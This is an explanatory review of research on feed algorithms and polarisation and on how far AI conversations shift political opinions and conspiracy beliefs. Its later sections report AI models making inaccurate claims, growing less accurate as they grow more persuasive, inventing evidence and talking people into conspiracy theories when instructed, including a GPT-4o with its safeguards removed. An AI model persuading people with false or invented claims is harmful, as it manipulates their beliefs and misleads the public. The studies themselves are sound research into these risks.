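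X's algorithm had a clearer effect. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on a combined measure of policy priorities and views on current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than people who stayed on the chronological feed to think the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable. People who switched in the other direction did not change their views. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

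Other experiments have changed how hostile or divisive a feed is. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down, without removing any. According to Northeastern University, people felt about two points cooler towards the other party when they saw more of these posts and two points warmer when they saw fewer.

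Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, then tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 participants. Some ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Others added news from a range of outlets, or posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. On average, the algorithms reduced the gap in warmth by about 1.5 points, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. On a broader index of affective polarisation, the reduction was only 0.03 standard deviations. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones.

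In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues published an experiment with Twitter bots in which they found that exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that shielding people from some opposing views might be beneficial. Bail's result conflicts with the CNN experiment, in which opposing news moderated people's views, and with Levy's, in which it slightly reduced dislike. This may be because short posts from political opponents provoke people more than news reports do, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

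### Effects on opinions and on dislike

The experiments give different answers for political opinions and for affective polarisation:

| What changed | For how long | Political opinions | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers watched CNN | Nearly 4 weeks | More moderate on topics CNN covered | Cooler towards Trump and other Republicans |
| Offers of opposing outlets on Facebook | 2 months | No clear change | Gap 0.58 points smaller |
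| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram | During the 2020 election | No clear change | No clear change |
| Slanted video recommendations | About 23 minutes | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations to the right | No clear change |
| Hostile posts on X moved down or up | 10 days | Not the main outcome | About 2 points warmer or cooler towards the other party |
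| Five alternative algorithms | 6 months | Not the main outcome | Gap about 1.5 points smaller |

The Fox viewers' move towards the centre on some topics would reduce issue polarisation if Democrats stayed where they were. X's algorithm may have increased it, because the shift to the right seemed to occur among Republicans and independents but not Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of this difference between the groups.

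Moving hostile posts down a feed may give a Republican fewer reasons to dislike Democrats, but it does not give her a reason to support free school lunches. The claim that people are polarised because they miss opposing arguments is therefore mainly about issue polarisation, and most feed experiments that measured opinions give it little support.

### Why CNN changed opinions when most feed changes did not

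The Fox viewers watched more than 20 hours of CNN in total, so they saw far more opposing political content than participants in the other experiments. In the Facebook experiment, reducing like-minded content mostly replaced it with posts from sources with no clear leaning. Participants saw about 71 posts a day from opposing sources, compared with 55 in the control group. If 7% of those posts were about politics, as in the median user's feed, they saw only about one more opposing political post a day than the control group.

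The video experiments made even less difference to what people watched. Among committed liberals and conservatives, slanted recommendations changed the liberal share of the videos they chose by 6 to 12 percentage points. Each person chose at most four videos, so the change was less than half a video per person.

CNN also gave people information that Fox had left out, whereas a new mix of Facebook friends may repeat familiar arguments. The experiments measured different opinions, too. The CNN experiment changed views about current events but hardly affected attitudes to race or climate change, so it is less surprising that a much smaller change on Facebook did not affect people's general ideology.

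The algorithm on X raised the share of conservative posts only from about 15% to 17%, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm on had an effect, and switching it off did not, because of the accounts people began to follow. Someone who follows an activist because of the algorithm still sees that activist's posts after switching it off. This is plausible, but people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Only about 1,200 participants started on that feed, so the finding needs to be replicated.

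If the explanation is right, the 2020 Meta experiments could not have shown that algorithms are harmless. Their participants had used the platforms before the experiments began, and may by then have formed the opinions and followed the accounts that the algorithms encouraged.

### Could short experiments miss slow effects?

Social media might also polarise people too slowly for an experiment to detect. As an invented example, suppose a feed pushes someone's opinion 0.2 points further from the centre each month on a 100-point scale. If none of this fades, the opinion moves 0.6 points in three months and 24 points in ten years. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, it moves 0.35 points in three months and never more than 0.4. Few experiments could tell 0.6 points from 0.35, so few could show whether a feed would eventually change someone's politics substantially or hardly at all.

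The evidence on whether effects build up is mixed. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of years of Facebook use, but their results did not differ between newer and longer-standing users. Stray and colleagues found that effects were still small after several months, by which time they think users had adjusted to the new feeds. The Fox viewers' new opinions faded within two months, but they had also gone back to watching Fox. Broockman and Kalla think that partisan channels keep renewing their viewers' loyalties. If so, a channel could have a large, lasting influence even though the effect of any one month of viewing soon fades.

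Ranking systems might also create a feedback loop by promoting partisan content that people click on, so that more people see it and click on it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. This supports the idea of a loop, but a more divided audience does not necessarily hold more divided opinions.

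An experiment on individual users also leaves the rest of society unchanged. Their friends still see the old feeds, and politicians and activists still write posts that do well in the old rankings. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. This is reasonable, but testing it would require changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with other communities. Until someone does this, the small effects in experiments are good evidence that adjusting one person's feed for a few months will not usually change their politics much, but weak evidence about what social media has done to society as a whole.

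## How far do AI conversations move political opinion, and is it the arguments that do it?

If Facebook cuts the like-minded posts in someone's feed, they may see one extra opposing political post a day. An AI assistant can give them dozens of claims in favour of a policy within 15 minutes and answer their objections as they raise them. If opinions depend on the arguments people have encountered, such a conversation should shift people's views much more than a change to their feed.

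In recent experiments, AI conversations have moved opinions on policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than expert human persuaders managed. The amount of information the AI supplies probably explains much of the effect. Tailoring arguments to the person and using psychological techniques seem to add little.

### Effects on candidates and policies

In December 2025, Nature published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates in an election. The American experiment ran during the 2024 presidential campaign and used several AI systems, including GPT-4o. The *Peer Review File*, in which reviewers discuss an early version of the article, gives shifts of 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale among more than 2,000 Americans.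 About a third of the effect remained over a month later.

Nature Asia reports that the AI also changed candidate preferences in Canada and Poland, and that facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the candidate on the political right. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded or more willing to listen than people who didn't know.

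Two or three points is a small effect, but by 2024 most American voters had already heard the main arguments about Donald Trump. AI conversations have had larger effects on opinions about policies, which people have usually heard less about.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models in conversations about 707 British political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive model was the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, 9.1 for Grok 3 and 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

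The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds only 1.6 points. Training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models, and made one of them, small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

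Some participants read a 200-word message written by an AI instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 points and a further 3.6. A short text therefore produced most of the effect of a conversation. The rest could come from the exchange itself or from reading more, since nine minutes of conversation contain much more than 200 words.

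An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4 in May 2024 to argue with 3,681 Americans about immigration or school teaching. Single messages and six-turn conversations moved opinion by about the same amount. The experiments could have detected a difference of about two points, so they probably didn't miss a larger one by chance. GPT-4 was an older model, and the researchers had told it to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade one another, which may have led it to use fewer facts.

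### AI conversations and campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the researchers had Americans either talk with one of four AI models or watch a video advertisement. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation raised it by 20.3.

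The conversations raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. The video on this issue failed to display, so Chen and colleagues adjusted a result from an earlier study and estimated that an advertisement would have had an effect of 5.9 points. On both issues, the conversation took much longer than the video, so although the AI had a larger effect per person, it may not have had a larger effect per minute.

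A November 2025 experiment tested four models on another 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds and Grok 4 the fewest. The August results were similar, with Claude Sonnet 4 changing the most minds and Grok 4 the fewest.

| Experiments | When they took place | Models | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | May 2024 | GPT-4 | 2.5 to 4 points on the opinion scale |
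| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2024 campaign | Several, including GPT-4o | 2 to 3 points on candidate preference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | December 2024 to May 2025 | 19, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 9.4 points on average |
| Chen and colleagues, first study | August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 | 14 to 20 more people in every hundred |
| Chen and colleagues, second study | November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4 | 19, 16, 15 and 12 more people in every hundred |

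The effects get larger down the table, but this is weak evidence that AI became several times more persuasive in 18 months. The experiments differed in country, issue and the instructions given to the AI. The last two rows count people who changed their answer to "support" or "oppose", while the others give the average movement along a scale.

### AI against practised human persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who had good reason to try hard. Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, without being told whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The models came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6), OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and xAI (Grok 4.20), and the researchers instructed the models to rely on information.

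To find talented amateurs, the researchers first held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers. The best tenth or so went on to face the AI. The researchers also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of whom had won world championships. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders in each of these groups could win £1,000.

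| Persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
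| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13 to 14 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the roughly one-point increase in their persuasiveness could be due to chance.

The AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues, and its average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual human persuader. Its advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. We would expect this difference if the AI persuades by telling people things they have not already heard.

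In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from the firm each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

This is very good evidence that AI is better than people at persuading strangers by text. It is weaker evidence about how AI compares with a debater speaking to an audience or a friend sending a message. The platform also blocked everyone from pasting text and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than they did.

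### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their later participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation in most of the experiments and five months after it in the one with canvassers. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

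A two-point shift that lasts for months after a conversation of about 14 minutes is impressive, though much less alarming than a 13-point shift. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, as Broockman and Kalla think partisan television does, but these experiments did not test that.

### Do more claims persuade more people?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set only asked it to be as persuasive as it could, and these conversations moved opinion by 8.3 points. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points.

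The researchers then measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. Instructions that led to more claims generally led to more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. Across all the models, instructions and training methods they tested, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

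The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so they can be confident that asking for facts made these models more persuasive. They can be less sure that the number of claims was the reason, because the same instructions may also have made the AI sound more certain or organise its case better. The correlation is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99.

Chen and colleagues used exactly the same instructions to provide information and found no overall benefit. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with them, compared with 20.4 when the researchers simply asked it to persuade. The researchers also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for how prominently they featured named sources, evidence and numbers. These ratings had almost no relationship with how far people changed their minds.

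This seriously undermines the claim that adding facts always adds persuasion, but it counts less against the idea that AI persuades by providing information, because rating how prominent the evidence is differs from counting claims. Newer models may also provide plenty of information without being asked, in which case further instructions to do so could just make them tedious.

Lin and colleagues stopped the AI from using facts, which made it less persuasive. But as Chen and colleagues point out, a model that has to avoid facts may become worse at conversation in general.

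If more claims do persuade more people, it may be because each claim adds a little to the case, as in the weighted sum of arguments that psychologists use to model attitudes. People might also take a long list of reasons as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. Or a longer list might work because it is more likely to include the one reason that matters to a particular person.

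To illustrate the last possibility, suppose Julia opposes free school lunches and each claim an AI makes has a 5% chance of being the one that changes her mind. Five claims would give the AI a 23% chance of convincing her, 12 claims a 46% chance, and 37 claims an 85% chance. The first few claims add the most to that chance, because later ones are more likely to come after she is already convinced. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations is correct.

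### Slowing the AI down

The best test of whether volume matters comes from the 2026 experiments. In their first contest with the AI, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To match the debaters, the researchers had the AI in some conversations write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before replying.

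The slower AI had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 1.7 points either way. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and its persuasive effect was 4.2 points smaller.

This rules out several explanations of the AI's advantage. The slower AI used the same models, so it had the same knowledge of psychology and skill with words. Participants also exchanged about as many messages with it, so the faster AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking for more turns.

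But the restriction changed several things at once. It removed about two-thirds of the claims and much of the explanation and detail that might have made each claim convincing. The delay gave people more time to think of objections, and may also have made them more likely to think they were talking to a person, since they rated the slower AI as more human. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary message length and delay independently, and then vary the number of claims in messages of the same length.

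Some evidence suggests that information mattered more than the other changes. When the AI slowed down, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. Perceived strength can differ from persuasiveness, but here both fell.

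The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The coached debaters' results suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, from about three to fewer than five. The slower AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have persuaded people in some other way.

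### The quality of each claim

Researchers have measured accuracy more than any other aspect of a claim's quality, and it does not seem to make claims more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effects between groups, compared with 89% for the total number of claims.

In 2025, the researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information. This did not make it detectably more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instructions to provide information, so this was a weak test of how much false claims can add to persuasion.

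Accuracy is also only one part of a claim's quality. "Free lunches cost the city £4 million last year" may be true and still not persuade Julia, because she objects to the state doing what she thinks parents should do. A good debater would notice this and answer her objection. None of these experiments varied how relevant or well reasoned the claims were while keeping the number of claims the same. Quality could therefore matter a great deal, and might explain how debaters did so well with so few claims.

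### Tailoring the message to the person

Personal data have so far made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people fear that AI will use them to find the perfect argument for each voter. In some of the 2025 conversations, researchers told the AI what the participant thought about the issue and why. In others, they had trained the system on personal information such as age, gender, party and ideology. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

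Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from personalising messages. GPT-4 wrote some participants a message based on their background and political views, and others a general one. The two kinds were about equally persuasive.

This fits Coppock's finding that different people respond to the same argument in much the same way, which would leave little to gain from choosing a different argument for each person. It also counts against the idea that a long list of claims works mainly because it is likely to include the one argument that would persuade a given person. If that were the whole explanation, an AI that knew someone's reasons should have found that argument more often.

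However, both studies tested the effect of information that the AI had before the conversation began. An AI also tailors its case when it reads someone's objection and answers it, whether or not it knows their age. This tailoring may be part of why conversations persuade more than fixed messages do, and it still happens when the AI is given no personal data beforehand.

### Psychological techniques

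Several techniques that psychologists and campaigners recommend worked worse than simply asking the AI to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. Another was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

Argyle and colleagues found a similar result with motivational interviewing, a therapy method in which people talk through their mixed feelings and find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 asked questions but offered no new arguments. This was often the least persuasive of their four approaches, and it had no clear effect on immigration views. If people could easily persuade themselves this way, it should have done better.

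For 71% of their conversations in 2026, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts.

Techniques that work for door-to-door canvassers may fail for an AI, because it has no personal experience to share and people may not care whether it judges them. The experiments therefore show that these techniques do not explain why current AI is persuasive, but not that the techniques never work.

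In one possible exception, Chen and colleagues found that people changed their minds more in conversations where the AI urged them to do something, such as sign a petition or call their representative. GPT-5 did this especially often when it wasn't instructed to concentrate on information, which was also when it was most persuasive. But the urging may not have caused the change, since an AI might suggest calling a representative only after someone has begun to agree. Similarly, people changed their minds less in conversations where the AI challenged them, but this doesn't prove that challenging people is a mistake, since an AI has more to challenge when someone keeps disagreeing.

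The tone and type of an argument may affect how people feel about disagreement even when their position doesn't change much. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, AI-written replies that used evidence instead of emotion made people more open to other views on the issue they cared about most, as did respectful replies.

### Does it help to be a machine?

People might also be easier for an AI to persuade because they think it has no agenda. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, showed people a message that contradicted their views. Some were told that an AI had written it, while others thought it came from a person or an advocacy group. The researchers had prepared the messages themselves but named ChatGPT, Bard or PaLM 2 as the AI (Walsh, 2025, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*).

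Participants thought the supposed AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them, even compared with an expert on the subject. When they thought the message came from an AI, participants in the vaccine and gun control experiments also said they were more receptive to it, and those in the gun control experiment felt about four points warmer towards the other side.

Being receptive is different from changing one's mind, though, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Experiments that directly measured belief change are less favourable to the idea. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which all participants talked with ChatGPT-4o about a false or unsupported political belief they held. Some were told they were talking to ChatGPT, some to a human expert and some to an ordinary person. Participants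 became less certain of their beliefs in all three groups. Believing that the AI was an expert made the conversations more persuasive, but knowing that it was ChatGPT did not.

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs also give little reason to think that an AI label makes an AI more persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes one with 554 people, in which an AI reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought it was human.

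Distrust, on the other hand, clearly makes an AI less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 in December 2025 and January 2026 about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

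Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Republicans and Democrats reacted in about the same way.

The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, much like the students in Taber and Lodge's experiment who looked for flaws in arguments from the other side. But most of the AI's persuasive effect remained. An AI that people regard as hostile to their party can still change their minds if its arguments are good enough, or if there are enough of them.

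Trust therefore affects how much people accept, but it is a poor explanation of why AI beats human experts. In the 2026 contest, the researchers did not tell participants which partner was the AI, though some participants must have guessed when 294 words arrived in a second. When the same models wrote less and more slowly, they lost their advantage over the coached debaters. The experiment cannot show how much of that loss came from people no longer recognising a machine, but Goel's results suggest that it was probably not much.

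### Accuracy fell as persuasion rose

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, according to an automated fact-checker whose judgements agreed closely with those of professionals. But the conditions that made the AI most persuasive usually made it less accurate:

| What changed | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | Rose by 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
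| Freely available models trained to persuade | Rose by 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o told to concentrate on information | Rose | 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions |

Newer models were not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

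Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data. Such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. People would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

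The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. An AI that has to find 25 facts in favour of a policy may use up the well-established ones and start to exaggerate or invent. This would explain why accuracy falls even though inaccurate claims are no more persuasive than accurate ones. It would also mean that persuasiveness and accuracy need not always conflict. When the researchers trained freely available models on examples of persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, although the models became no more persuasive.

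People talking to an AI are unlikely to correct its inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

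## Do true and well-supported positions have an advantage?

If false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, a persuasive AI might help whoever controls it, whether or not they are right. But a true position should have more good evidence behind it, so its supporters could still win more often. Experiments on conspiracy theories and factual puzzles suggest that they do win more often, but mainly when the AI has to stick to true claims or when someone argues the other side.

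### The case for optimism

In the Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. He considers violence and moving documentaries symmetric because either side can use them equally well. For example, a health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos.

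The optimistic argument has four premises:

1. The side that is right can usually offer better evidence and reasoning.
2. People can tell better arguments from worse ones, at least slightly more often than chance.
3. They change their opinions accordingly.
4. They hear good arguments from both sides.

If all four conditions hold, opinion should drift towards the truth. Alexander expects this to happen slowly, and only when both people have chosen to take part, respect each other and have no audience to impress.

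The second premise seems to conflict with the evidence that people rate their own side's arguments too generously. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes an answer from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that reasoning evolved for persuading others and defending one's own views. On this theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, since a listener will point out any flaws. They are more demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments, because otherwise they would be easy to mislead.

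In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this with a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants solved logic problems, explained their answers, and then judged what they thought were other people's explanations, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to reject it when it was invalid. But someone judging a logic problem has all the information they need, which is rarely true in politics.

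The first premise can also fail. In a later essay, Alexander worries that debate might sometimes favour the wrong side. He had been reading Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes traditions that work for reasons their followers can't explain. Cooks in parts of the Amazon, for example, spend days processing bitter manioc, which removes cyanide that would poison them slowly. Someone who wanted to skip the tedious steps might easily win an argument with cooks who couldn't say what the steps were for.

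### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of the optimistic argument, because many psychologists thought people believed them for emotional or social reasons and that evidence would not change their minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent about eight minutes trying to talk some of them out of the belief, and chatted with the others about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

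The AI reduced belief by 16.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second, relative to the control group. In the first experiment, 27% of the people it argued with ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not detectably shrunk two months later, whereas most of AI's effect on policy opinions fades within months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true.

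About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not reduce belief in these. The estimate is very imprecise because the group was so small, but the result is what we would expect if true positions have an advantage.

It would also predict that debunking works less well when there is little evidence yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations reduced belief by about 7 points relative to a control group, roughly half as much as in the 2024 experiments. A plain list of the known facts reduced it by only about one point.

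### Are facts the active ingredient?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of these conversations at a time. The two experiments had 2,193 participants. These are the results of the first:

| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its messages short | 13.8 |
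| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

In the first experiment, only the last change, an instruction that removed facts, sources and reasoning together, made a clear difference. The experiment could have missed any difference smaller than about half the normal effect. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief reduced it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. These results are strong evidence that the effect depends mostly on what the AI tells people, but they don't show whether the facts, sources or reasoning matter.

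The short conversations with conspiracy believers contained about 18 claims instead of 26 and showed no sign of working less well. In the British political experiments, slowing the AI down cut the number of claims by two-thirds and made it clearly less persuasive. The larger cut may explain the difference. Conspiracy believers had also told the AI their reasons beforehand, so it could start with the evidence that mattered to them.

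People might also have changed their minds because they trusted the AI rather than because its arguments were good. To test this, the researchers pooled three controlled experiments with 2,594 participants. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added about 2 points to the effect, but people with low trust still moved by nearly 11 points. According to the same paper, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar results when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

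The AI reduced belief by 7 points relative to the control group even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their theory. This contrasts with a warning from the cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar, quoted in Nautilus, that information alone should have little effect on beliefs that tie people to their family, religion or party.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

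These results show that people respond to what looks like evidence, and an AI can invent evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false. In three of the four experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence.

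| AI | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

There was no control group, but conversations about unrelated subjects hardly change belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI could lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and said they learned more from the arguments in favor. Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

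The truth had an advantage in some other respects. The first model in the table moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. When another AI then corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The share of people who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking and rose by at most 9 points after promotion. People are probably more cautious about publicly supporting a theory than about partly believing it.

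It is easier to test whether truth has an advantage on questions with known answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles about physics, probability and logic with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared two AI models with human persuaders who had a financial incentive. Both models were better than the humans at steering people towards wrong answers, but only one was better at steering them towards right ones.

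Mercier and Sperber could still be right that people evaluate arguments fairly well. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but that helps little if the premises are invented and the reader has no time to look them up.

### Why true statements are not enough

A simple instruction to an AI model can give true positions an advantage. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as good at debunking them. This was partly because in 15% of conversations it did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was about two-thirds as persuasive as it was without the instruction.

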